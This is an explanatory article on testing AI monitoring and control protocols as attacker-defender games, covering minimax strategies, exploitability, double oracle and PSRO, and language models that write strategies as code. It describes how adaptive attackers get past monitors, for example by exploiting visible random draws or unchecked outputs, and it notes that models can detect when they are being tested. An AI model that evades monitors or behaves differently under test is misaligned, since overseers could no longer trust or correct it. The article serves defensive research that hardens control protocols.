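# Testing AI control protocols with game-theoretic population methods

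## What does it mean to test an AI monitoring scheme as a game?

A control protocol is a set of rules for monitoring, checking and limiting an AI system, meant to prevent serious harm even if the system tries to cause it. The rules work from outside the model, without retraining it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists monitors for hardware activity, users, inputs and outputs, a model's internal computations and its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes treating the model like an untrusted insider at a company, with access control, anomaly detection, logging and auditing. It also describes a hierarchy in which a monitor that uses few resources checks the model's outputs first and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to one that uses more.

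Whoever sets up such a protocol must choose which outputs to check, how closely to check them, and how much suspicion should stop a task. They would also like to know how much harm could still get through. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work this out. It treats the problem as a contest between a defender, who sets the monitoring scheme, and an attacker, who tries to cause harm without being detected.

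### Why a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence

The obvious test, running known attacks against the protocol and counting how many succeed, is a sensible way to look for ordinary faults, but it doesn't account for an attacker who adapts to the protocol. Such an attacker will target the places they know nobody inspects, whereas a machine part does not wear out faster there. For this reason, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate inspection problems from quality control and accident prevention, where no adversary acts strategically.

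A protocol that scores well against attacks written before it existed may still fail against attacks written specifically for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that red teams, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, sometimes miss vulnerabilities, and that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attack. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which attacks got past several layers of safeguards because they were designed to break each layer.

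A developer also can't rely on watching how the model behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. The game avoids this problem by making harm the attacker's goal from the start.

A poker program can lose far more to an opponent adapted to it than to a fixed one. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to train a program to play Leduc poker, a tiny research version of the game. The program lost 0.72 chips per game to a strong opponent that had not adapted to it. Their worst-case calculation implies that an opponent built to beat it would win about 2.4 chips per game, averaged over the two seats. Judging the program by its match results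 would therefore underestimate its weakness by a factor of about three.

### The players, the payoff and the worst case

Suppose the defender has $m$ protocols and the attacker has $n$ attacks. Each protocol and each attack is a pure strategy. Let $L_{ij}$ be the probability that attack $j$ causes harm that protocol $i$ fails to detect. The defender wants this probability to be low and the attacker wants it to be high. The game is zero-sum if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

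Neither player has to stick to one option. A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among several strategies at random with fixed probabilities. The defender's mixed strategy is a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the attacker's is a similar list $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$. If both players draw independently, the expected loss is

$$L(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_i\, L_{ij}\, y_j .$$

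A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent strategy. For an attacker facing $x$, it is any $y$ that maximises $L(x,y)$. The loss from a mixture of attacks is a weighted average of the losses from the single attacks, so no mixture can beat the best single attack. This simplifies the defender's worst-case loss, the expected loss against the attacker's best response:

$$W(x) = \max_{y} L(x,y) = \max_{j} \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i\, L_{ij} .$$

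A cautious defender picks the $x$ that makes $W(x)$ as small as possible. That smallest worst-case loss is the minimax value of the game, $v$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the attacker, reasoning the same way from the other side, arrives at the same number:

$$v = \min_{x}\max_{y} L(x,y) = \max_{y}\min_{x} L(x,y) .$$

Given a complete table of losses, the defender can find $v$ by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve well. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) describes this program, in which the defender minimises a number $v$ subject to the condition that no attack has an expected loss above $v$.

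A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(x^*, y^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a zero-sum game the condition reads

$$L(x^*, y) \le L(x^*, y^*) \le L(x, y^*) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

and the loss at the equilibrium is $v$. The left-hand inequality is the one a safety engineer cares about. It caps the loss at $v$ for any attacker in the game, including a foolish one or one that has never heard of equilibria. The defender does not have to predict that the attacker will play $y^*$.

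Last comes exploitability, which is how far a strategy's worst-case result falls short of the best result that can be guaranteed. For the defender,

$$E(x) = W(x) - v .$$

Exploitability is zero for a strategy that attains the minimax value and positive for every other. Usage of the term varies in the literature. Timbers and colleagues average the two players' shortfalls, so their figure describes a pair of strategies. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, use a related measure called regret, which is what a player could gain by switching to another strategy while everyone else stays put. For a pair of strategies, they take the larger of the two players' regrets.

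### A worked example

Take two protocols, D1 and D2, and two attacks, A1 and A2, with these probabilities of undetected harm:

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable here. If the defender always uses D1, the attacker prefers A2. The defender then prefers D2, the attacker switches to A1, and the defender switches back to D1.

If the defender uses D1 with probability $p$, the expected loss is $0.1p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.4p$ against A1 and $0.6p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.4p$ against A2. Raising $p$ lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives $0.3 = 0.8p$, so $p = 0.375$ and the expected loss is 0.35 against either attack.

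Similarly, if the attacker plays A1 with probability $q$, the loss is $0.6 - 0.5q$ against D1 and $0.2 + 0.3q$ against D2. Both losses equal 0.35 at $q = 0.5$. The defender can guarantee a loss of at most 0.35 and the attacker can guarantee a loss of at least 0.35, so the value of the game is 0.35. The general formula for two-by-two games with this circular pattern in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the same value.

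Four defender strategies compare as follows:

| Probability of D1 | Loss against A1 | Loss against A2 | Worst-case loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

A team whose test set contained only A1 would choose D1 and report a loss of 0.1, even though D1 has the highest worst-case loss of the four protocols. Adding A2 to the test set and averaging does not fix this, because what matters is a protocol's maximum loss over attacks, and an average hides it. With the two attacks in equal numbers, every row of the table averages 0.35, so the test cannot distinguish a defender with no exploitable weakness from one that loses 0.6 to an attacker who chooses the most damaging attack.

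The same numbers show why it matters which definition of exploitability is used. If a defender always uses D1 and an attacker plays each attack half the time, the defender's shortfall is 0.25 and the attacker's is zero. The averaged definition gives this pair a score of 0.125, which is half the defender's shortfall, the figure that matters for safety.

The guarantee of 0.35 covers only A1, A2 and mixtures of them. An attack missing from the table could do much better, which is why the search for new attackers matters so much in practice. Wellman and colleagues list three ways a game built from simulations can differ from the real one: the simulator may only approximate reality, the table usually covers just some of the possible strategies, and its payoffs come from noisy or sparse samples.

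### Who moves first

In a zero-sum game, a defender who plays a minimax strategy is no worse off if the attacker learns its probabilities. If the defender publishes $x$ first, the attacker will inflict $W(x)$, so the defender chooses the $x$ that minimises it, and the loss is $\min_x \max_y L(x,y)$. If the attacker has to publish $y$ first, the loss is $\max_y \min_x L(x,y)$. By von Neumann's theorem the two values are equal, so neither player is disadvantaged by moving first. In the example, an attacker who knows that the defender plays D1 with probability 0.375 still inflicts an expected loss of 0.35 with either A1 or A2, so knowing the probability doesn't help.

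Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, also note that when a finite two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, the defender can take a strategy from one and the attacker a strategy from another, and the pair is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker is playing.

All of this depends on keeping each random draw hidden until the attacker has committed to an attack. If the attacker can see which protocol came up, it plays A2 against D1 and A1 against D2, and the expected loss becomes

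$$0.375 \times 0.6 + 0.625 \times 0.5 = 0.5375 .$$

That is worse than using D2 every time, which loses at most 0.5. Randomisation helps only while the draw is secret. If the defender draws once and reuses the result for a thousand tasks, the attacker has a thousand chances to infer it, so a defender relying on the mixture needs to draw again for each task.

### False alarms and lost usefulness

So far the defender has cared only about undetected harm. Real defenders also want to limit spending on monitoring, delays caused by strict protocols, and false alarms that stop honest work. When the defender's payoff includes these concerns, the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss.

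An added loss is easy to handle when it depends only on the defender's own choice. Suppose D1 makes the system less useful, and the defender counts this as a loss of 0.08 on the same scale as the probability of undetected harm. (Choosing that number is a value judgement that no algorithm can supply.) The defender's losses in the D1 row rise to 0.18 and 0.68. The attacker does not care about the 0.08, but it cannot influence it either, so adding it to the attacker's payoff does not change any best response. Avenhaus and Krieger state this as a general equivalence between games, so the defender can still solve a zero-sum game with the adjusted numbers.

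Although D1 now loses more usefulness, the defender still uses it with probability 0.375, because that mixture makes the attacker indifferent between its options. The attacker's mixture changes instead, to A1 with probability 0.6. The value rises to 0.38, of which 0.35 is undetected harm and 0.03 is lost usefulness. The defender drops D1 altogether only if the usefulness lost by using it exceeds 0.4.

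False alarms are harder to handle because they happen when the system is behaving well. If the attacker can also choose to do nothing wrong, the loss from false alarms depends on both players' choices and the adjustment no longer works. When attacks are a tiny fraction of all tasks, though, this loss barely depends on the attacker, and treating it as a constant is close enough. In the inspection models of Avenhaus and Krieger, a false alarm hurts both the inspector and the inspected party, which no zero-sum game can represent. Without false alarms, the best inspection schedule in their zero-sum models depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. With false alarms, the schedule for a single interim inspection also depends on how much the inspected party minds a false accusation compared with how much it gains from a longer delay before detection. Nobody has a good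 way to measure this trade-off for an AI system.

The order of moves starts to matter too. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example. A row player chooses a or b, a column player chooses c or d, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the row player chooses a, which gives a higher payoff than b whatever the column player does. The column player therefore chooses c, and the row player gets 1. If the row player can instead commit publicly to playing a and b half the time each, c and d give the column player the same payoff. Assuming the column player breaks the tie in favour of d, the row player averages 2.5. (Playing b slightly more often removes the need for this assumption.) Announcing the strategy, which was harmless in the zero-sum game, helps the row player here.

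von Stengel finds the same advantage in a model of repeated inspection. An inspector who commits to a randomised schedule leads the other party to obey the rules for as long as inspections remain, whereas without the commitment that party would sometimes violate them. It is tempting to hope for similar deterrence from a published control protocol. But deterrence needs an opponent that loses something when caught, and a developer who is unsure what the system wants cannot count on that.

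A developer in this position can still minimise its worst-case loss, $W(x)$. Because $W(x)$ contains only the defender's own losses, the resulting strategy limits the damage from an attacker with any goals, though it may be needlessly strict against one that wants something other than maximum harm. The developer needs to be careful about whose payoffs go into the table, because outside zero-sum games, minimising the attacker's best result is different from minimising the defender's own worst-case loss. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a defender with one guard and three targets should guard each a third of the time to hold down the attacker's payoff, but should guard them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 to protect its own.

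A game can also limit the rate of false alarms instead of penalising each one in the payoffs. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study an inspector who announces a test procedure in advance, with payoffs that do not depend on when an alarm comes. For a given false-alarm rate, the inspector solves a standard minimax problem by choosing the procedure that minimises the probability of missing a violation, assuming the violator picks whatever violation is hardest to detect. The players' preferences affect only the choice of false-alarm rate, which is set so that the inspected party is indifferent between obeying and cheating. A developer who knows nothing about the attacker's preferences can set the rate by hand, say at one honest task in a hundred, and then look for the protocol with the lowest worst-case loss among those that stay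 within it.

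## How does population training find attackers, step by step?

Population training automates the search for attacks that are missing from the table of losses. It starts with one or two strategies for each side and works out how each side should mix its strategies. A procedure called the oracle then looks for a new strategy that does better against the opponent's mixture. Population training adds this strategy to the population, which is the set of attacker and defender strategies found so far, and repeats the process.

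The approach grew out of empirical game-theoretic analysis, which studies a complicated game by simulating a few strategies and solving the small game among them. Wellman and colleagues trace the idea to 2000, and the earliest explicit case they know of is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis. Walsh simulated bidding strategies in an auction that assembles supply chains, estimated their payoffs and looked for approximate equilibria. He chose the strategies himself from a family with adjustable parameters.

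The double oracle algorithm automated that choice. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) applied it to a robot that had to cross a mapped hall while spending as little time as possible in view of an adversary's hidden sensors. The robot has too many possible paths to list in a table, but a standard shortest-path algorithm can quickly find the best path against any fixed mixture of sensor placements. That algorithm served as the robot's oracle, and a second oracle picked the best sensor placement against the robot's mixture of paths.

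Most games have no such convenient algorithm. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning as the oracle instead, and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. (A policy is a complete rule for how to act in every situation.)

### The loop

In outline, double oracle works like this:

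```
start with one defender strategy and one attacker strategy
repeat:
    simulate every pairing that is not yet in the payoff table
    solve the meta-game for a defender mixture x and an attacker mixture y
    high = the loss when the attacker best-responds to x
    low  = the loss when the defender best-responds to y
    if high = low, stop and return x
    add each best response that improves on its side's current result
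```

The meta-game is the game whose only moves are the strategies in the population. We solve it with the same linear program as before, on a smaller table. The table grows slowly. With $a$ defender strategies and $b$ attacker strategies, adding one of each creates $a + b + 1$ new pairings, and the old entries stay valid. Each entry is a probability, so estimating it takes many simulated runs.

The numbers *high* and *low* come from searching all strategies, including those outside the population:

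$$\text{low} = \min_i L(i, y), \qquad \text{high} = \max_j L(x, j).$$

*High* is the current defender's worst-case loss $W(x)$, *low* is the minimum loss the attacker is sure to inflict by playing $y$, and the value $v$ of the full game lies between them. These bounds hold whether or not the loop has finished, so the developer can still use them if time runs out. The difference between *high* and *low* is the sum of the two players' shortfalls. Lanctot and colleagues call this sum NashConv and use it to measure exploitability.

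### A third attack

Suppose that a third attack, A3, exists, with a 0.4 probability of undetected harm against D1 and 0.7 against D2:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Assume also that D1 and D2 are the only protocols available to the defender and that there is no fourth attack. Starting from D1 and A1, double oracle takes four rounds:

| Round | Defender's mixture | Attacker's mixture | Low | High | Added |
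|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | A2 |
| 2 | D1 | A2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | D2 |
| 3 | 3/8 D1, 5/8 D2 | 1/2 A1, 1/2 A2 | 0.35 | 0.5875 | A3 |
| 4 | 5/7 D1, 2/7 D2 | 3/7 A2, 4/7 A3 | 0.486 | 0.486 | nothing |

In round 3 the meta-game is exactly the two-by-two game of the earlier example, and its solution promises a loss of 0.35. The attacker's oracle then tries everything against that mixture and finds A3, which inflicts

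$$0.375 \times 0.4 + 0.625 \times 0.7 = 0.5875 .$$

The defender's real worst-case loss was two thirds higher than its loss in the meta-game. Adding A3 to the table and solving again recovers some of the difference. A3 does more harm than A1 against both protocols, so the attacker stops using A1 and the defender only has to balance A2 against A3. If the defender plays D1 with probability $p$, A2 causes a loss of $0.2 + 0.4p$ and A3 causes a loss of $0.7 - 0.3p$. These are equal at $p = 5/7$, where the loss is about 0.486.

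Changing the mixture lowers the loss from 0.5875 to 0.486, but no mixture of D1 and D2 can bring it back to 0.35. To get below 0.486, the developer would need a new protocol. In a larger game, the defender's oracle would be searching for one at the same time.

Population training keeps strategies that the current solution doesn't use, because a later solution may need them. A1, for example, has probability zero in round 2, when the defender has only D1, and probability one half in round 3, after D2 is added. According to *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), researchers on co-evolution, who evolve competing populations of programs, independently ran into the same problem. Their populations would lose a trait that looked useless and later need it again, so the researchers built archives to preserve old traits.

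### Why exact double oracle ends at an equilibrium

In a finite game with exact oracles, the loop must eventually stop at an equilibrium. The proof is short and similar to the one McMahan and colleagues give.

Let $u = L(x, y)$ be the value of the current meta-game. No protocol in the population gets the loss below $u$ against $y$, because otherwise the defender would have used it, and likewise no attack in the population gets the loss above $u$ against $x$. The oracles search outside the population as well as inside it, so they do at least as well as its members, and $\text{low} \le u \le \text{high}$.

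If the loop has not stopped, at least one of these inequalities is strict, so one side has a best response that beats every strategy it already has and must therefore be new. The full game has $m$ protocols and $n$ attacks, and the loop starts with one of each, so the loop can add a new strategy at most $m + n - 2$ times. It therefore stops after at most $m + n - 1$ rounds.

When population training stops, $\text{low} = u = \text{high}$. No attack in the full game inflicts more than $u$ on $x$, and no protocol loses less than $u$ against $y$, so $x$ and $y$ form a Nash equilibrium of that game. Since $v$ lies between $\text{low}$ and $\text{high}$, $u = v$.

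The example needed all $2 + 3 - 1 = 4$ rounds, so double oracle saved nothing there. It saves work when most strategies are bad and never enter the table. In one of the robot problems, the adversary had 328 possible sensor placements and double oracle finished in 47 rounds, so it added at most 47 of them. McMahan and colleagues report that double oracle took 8.4 seconds, against 104 seconds for solving the whole game as one linear program. On a finer map with 92 placements, double oracle took 18 seconds and the linear program took almost two and a half hours, although the linear program was short of memory on that map.

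The proof doesn't show that the loop finishes quickly. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of game states if ties are broken badly. The proof also requires a finite list of strategies, but an attacker with adjustable numerical settings has infinitely many. For such games, *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves a weaker result. The loop may run forever if the user requires an exact equilibrium, but it stops after finitely many rounds if the user accepts one from which neither player can gain more than some small $\epsilon$ by switching strategies.

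### Which opponent should a new strategy train against?

Bighashdel and colleagues explain that PSRO relaxes double oracle in three ways. It gets payoffs from simulation, it can use an approximate oracle, and it can train a new strategy against a mixture other than the meta-game's equilibrium. Much of the research on PSRO is about how the designer should choose that mixture.

The most common target is the equilibrium of the meta-game, which is also the one the proof above covers. However, the meta-game may represent the full game poorly, especially early on. For example, an attacker trained in round 3 learns to beat a defender that plays D1 with probability 3/8, but that probability depends entirely on which attacks are in the table. Bighashdel and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the equilibrium of the restricted game.

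Another option is to train only against the opponent's latest strategy. When both players have the same role, this is self-play, which worked very well in chess and Go. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains when to expect this success. Beating the latest opponent means improving against everyone if players have something like a single skill rating, but not if strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

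The example has such a circle. The best attack against D1 is A2, the best protocol against A2 is D2, the best attack against D2 is A3, and the best protocol against A3 is D1 again. Training against the latest opponent repeats this circle forever. A developer who stopped just after the defender switched to D2 would see a loss of 0.2, but the next attacker would cause a loss of 0.7.

Lanctot and colleagues measured a related failure. They trained pairs of agents together in a simple laser-tag game, then matched agents across training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The agents had adapted to their particular partners, so their average reward fell by 34 percent on the smallest map and by 72 percent on a larger one. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 5.5 and 15 percent.

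Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, uses the uniform average of all the opponent's past strategies, counting repeats, as the target. This needs no payoff table, which saves a lot of simulation. In zero-sum games the averages approach an equilibrium, but they can move away from it along the way. Suppose that in the example the players start with D1 and A2, and each then adds a best response to the other's average every round. After 14 rounds, the defender has played D1 ten times, which is exactly its equilibrium share of 5/7. But A3 then makes up 6/7 of the attacker's average, so the defender keeps adding D1. After 20 rounds, D1's share has risen to 0.8, and the worst-case loss is back up to 0.52.

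Projected replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced along with PSRO, is a compromise between the equilibrium and the average. The replicator equation comes from evolutionary game theory, where a strategy's share of the population grows if it does better than average. For the attacker it reads

$$\frac{dy_j}{dt} = y_j \left[ L(x, j) - L(x, y) \right],$$

and the defender's equation has the opposite sign inside the brackets. The projection step then stops any strategy's probability from falling below $\gamma / K$, where $K$ is the number of strategies on that side and $\gamma$ is a setting. In their tests on Leduc poker, $\gamma = 0.4$ gave the lowest exploitability. With three attacks in the table, that would keep A1 at a probability of at least 0.133, so a new defender would still have to train against it.

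The mixture with this floor is for training. It is generally not an equilibrium, so it is the wrong mixture to deploy or to use when reporting a worst-case loss. Bighashdel and colleagues recount a similar argument about research comparisons, that scoring each method by its own training mixture makes the scores partly reflect the choice of mixture and not just the quality of the population. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate functions to return the mixture to train against and the mixture to evaluate. It searches for better versions of both functions with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the variants that score well.

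Unlike the other methods, rectified Nash trains each strategy with positive probability in the equilibrium only against the opponents that it already beats or ties with. Balduzzi and colleagues, who proposed it, wanted a varied population of specialists. They argue that training on weaknesses works against this, because a rock player trained to do better against paper becomes more like scissors. They tested the method on Colonel Blotto and a smoother related game. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide ten coins among three areas, and the higher stake wins each area. For the same number of oracle calls, rectified Nash produced stronger populations than the equilibrium, the uniform average or self-play. Self-play did worst, but it improved when they kept every agent it had produced instead of only the last. In Blotto it then slightly outperformed the equilibrium and uniform targets, so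 discarding old strategies had caused much of its weakness in that game.

Rectified Nash can stop before it reaches an equilibrium. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) proves this by adding a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors. The new move earns 0.4 against each of the other three, so the only equilibrium is to always play it. Once the population holds rock, paper and scissors, the rock player trains against an equal mix of rock and scissors, the two moves it ties with or beats. Against that mix, rock earns 0.5 and the new move only 0.4. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the algorithm adds nothing and stops. An oracle that trained against the ordinary equilibrium, one third of each, would have found the fourth move immediately.

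This is a serious defect for a control protocol, because a defender that trains only against attacks it already stops learns nothing about the ones that get through. Rectified Nash also assumes that both players choose from the same set of strategies, which makes it obvious what "beating" an opponent means, but attackers and defenders have different strategies.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove a limit on every rule that computes the target from the current payoff table alone. These rules include the equilibrium, the uniform average and projected replicator dynamics. For any such rule and any game size, there is a game on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy, even with perfect oracles. The proof constructs a bad game for each rule, so it doesn't show that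 any of them is bad on ordinary games. It does suggest looking for information outside the table.

Anytime PSRO does this by choosing the mixture with the lowest worst-case loss against *all* opponents, including ones outside the population. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the mixture as adjusting while the opponent's best response is still training against it. In round 3 of the example, the attacker in training would discover A3 and the defender would move to 5/7 without waiting for the next round. This suits a developer who may have to stop at any time, because the worst-case loss cannot rise from one round to the next, except through errors in training.

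Zhang and colleagues train several candidate strategies against different targets and estimate how low exploitability could go if each one joined the population. They then add the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent they trained to make that estimate. They report lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO for the same amount of simulated play. Their measure of exploitability averages the two players' shortfalls.

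### How the oracle works

While an oracle is training a new attacker, the defender's strategies and their probabilities don't change. Before each practice run, the program draws one defender from the mixture, and the attacker can't see which one was drawn. To the attacker, the defender is part of an environment with fixed rules, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning is designed for. If the reward is 1 for undetected harm and 0 otherwise, the attacker's average reward estimates $L(x, j)$, the quantity a best response maximises. Training a defender works the same way with the roles reversed.

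This is slow, because each round is a full training run and each new strategy may have to relearn the basics. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also trained a fixed number of strategies in parallel, each against the ones below it in a hierarchy. But all of the strategies kept changing, and McAleer, Fox and colleagues found that this version often failed to converge even on small random games. In their own parallel version, the guarantee depends on only one of the strategies still in training, the lowest. It trains against strategies that are already frozen, and is frozen in turn when it stops improving. The strategies above it start training early, while some of their opponents are still changing.

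A learned best response is only approximate, and the consequences differ for the two sides. If the attacker's oracle returns an attack $\hat{\jmath}$ that falls short of the best one, then

$$L(x, \hat{\jmath}) \le W(x),$$

and the developer underestimates the defender's worst-case loss. Suppose the attacker's oracle in the example had missed A3. The loop would have stopped in round 3 with *high* and *low* both at 0.35. It would have looked like a perfect equilibrium, and the true worst-case loss would have been 0.5875.

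A weak defender oracle damages the safety claim less than a weak attacker oracle does. The developer may end up with a worse protocol than necessary, but testing it against a good attacker will still show correctly how bad it is. When computing power is limited, it therefore makes sense to give the attacker's oracle the larger share, at least for the final measurement.

Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for the point where neither oracle can find an improvement. It means roughly that nobody managed to show, with the resources available, that this point was not an equilibrium.

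### Strategies written as programs

The oracle can be a language model that writes each new strategy as a Python program, as in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead of a procedure that trains a neural network. The rest of the loop is unchanged. The programs play each other, their results fill a payoff table, and the equilibrium of that table determines which opponents the next program must beat.

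The prompt contains the rules of the game, the required program format, and a description of the current opponents. The opponents are programs too, so the description can be their source code or a summary written by a language model. Hennes and colleagues tried three ways of using the model's answer. The simplest is to accept the first program. Another is to test the program against the opponents' mixture and, if it loses, send the result back to the model for up to ten revisions. The third is to use AlphaEvolve for the whole search.

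They ran 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws. The equilibrium of this game is trivial, since a player who throws at random cannot lose on average, so the interest lies in exploiting opponents without becoming predictable. They tested the final mixtures against 43 hand-written programs from past competitions. The table shows the average score per match and the loss to whichever of the 43 did best:

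| Oracle | Average score | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Revision, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| First answer, with opponents' descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| First answer, with no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (ordinary PSRO) | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The comparison between the two "first answer" rows is the most informative. Without information about its opponents, the model wrote programs that did well on average, but one of the 43 opponents could beat them badly. Telling the model which opponents it had to beat cut the largest loss by a factor of nine and hardly changed average performance.

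In repeated Leduc poker, better search reduced the largest loss from 19.6 with the language model's first answers to 9.8 with revision and 4.4 with AlphaEvolve. With reinforcement learning, the largest loss was 58.4. But these losses are against only three fixed opponents, one of which always folds when it can. An opponent trained against the final mixture might win more. The results show that a language model can be a much better oracle than one particular reinforcement learning set-up, but they don't show how far the measured losses are from the true worst case.

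Writing strategies as code lets a developer see how an attacker works by reading its program. One of the rock-paper-scissors programs, for example, ran 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw side by side and gave most weight to those with the best record. A neural network with the same behaviour would be much harder to understand. If an oracle finds an attack that a protocol misses, readable code makes it easier to tell whether the cause is a flaw in the protocol or a mistake in the simulator.

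It also changes what the attacker knows, because an oracle that reads the defenders' source code has more information than one that learns from wins and losses. The worst-case loss already allows for an attacker who knows this much, as long as each draw stays secret. The practical limit is prompt length. Including only the strategies that the equilibrium uses can leave a single opponent in the prompt, and Hennes and colleagues suspect that the model then writes a narrow counter to it. Including the five most probable opponents generally worked better. They leave open whether the method can handle games as large as StarCraft, where even describing the situation to the model is difficult.

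The method also works when the two sides have different options, as attackers and defenders do, unlike the players in rock-paper-scissors or poker. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one population of programs that solve problems, such as packing items into bins, and another of programs that generate hard problems for them. The solvers generalised better than solvers from the same search procedure trained on a fixed source of problems.

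The two sides can use different training targets. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) have a language model write both navigation programs and the environments that test them. Each new environment is whichever of several candidates is hardest for the equilibrium mixture of all programs so far, while each new program trains only on the latest environment. They found that the mixture was essential, because keeping only the newest program led to failures on environments that earlier programs had solved.

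## What can be read from the table of attackers against defenders?

When population training stops, the developer has a mixture of protocols to deploy and a table of each protocol's estimated loss against each attack. The table helps show which attacks forced this mixture and whether one protocol is simply better than another. But every entry comes from a limited number of simulated runs, so the developer also needs to know how far random error could have shifted these results.

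### Which strategies matter

Solving the table gives each strategy a probability, which is often zero. In the earlier example with three attacks, the defender plays D1 with probability 5/7 and D2 with probability 2/7, and the attacker never uses A1. The strategies a player uses must all do equally well against the opponent's mixture, because otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. A2 and A3 both cause a loss of 0.486. A1 would cause a loss of

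$$\tfrac{5}{7} \times 0.1 + \tfrac{2}{7} \times 0.5 = 0.214 .$$

The shortfall of about 0.27 is A1's regret at the equilibrium, and Wellman and colleagues describe how analysts use this quantity to rank strategies.

A1 is also dominated, which means another attack, A3, does more harm against every protocol in the table. Deleting A1 therefore does not change the value of the game.

An attack that has zero probability at equilibrium but isn't dominated deserves more attention than a dominated one. Suppose a fourth attack causes a loss of 0.65 against D1 and 0.05 against D2. It is the most harmful attack against D1, but it causes a loss of 0.479 against the equilibrium mixture, just under the equilibrium loss of 0.486, so the attacker doesn't use it. If the developer later raised D1's probability above 0.75, perhaps to save money, this attack would become the attacker's best choice.

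Dominance depends on which protocols are in the table. A new protocol that reliably stopped A3 but let A1 through would make A1 useful again.

### Ladders and cycles

In the simplest kind of table, each protocol has a fixed strength, each attack has a fixed difficulty, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two. The same protocol is then best against every attack, so the defender gains nothing by randomising.

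Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to split any table of scores into a part that averages explain and a remainder that they don't. For the running example, the averages of the rows and columns predict these losses:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, actual | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D1, predicted | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| D2, actual | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
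| D2, predicted | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

D1 is better than D2 by 0.1 on average, but D2 lets through only a third as many A2 attacks as D1 does. The defender therefore needs both, which the averages alone would not show.

The opposite extreme is a pure cycle. Take three new protocols P, Q and R, and three new attacks X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
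| Q | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average loss is 0.3 for every protocol and every attack. Each protocol has a loss of 0.1 against one attack, 0.3 against another and 0.5 against the third. Any one protocol used alone therefore has a worst-case loss of 0.5, and using each a third of the time reduces that to 0.3.

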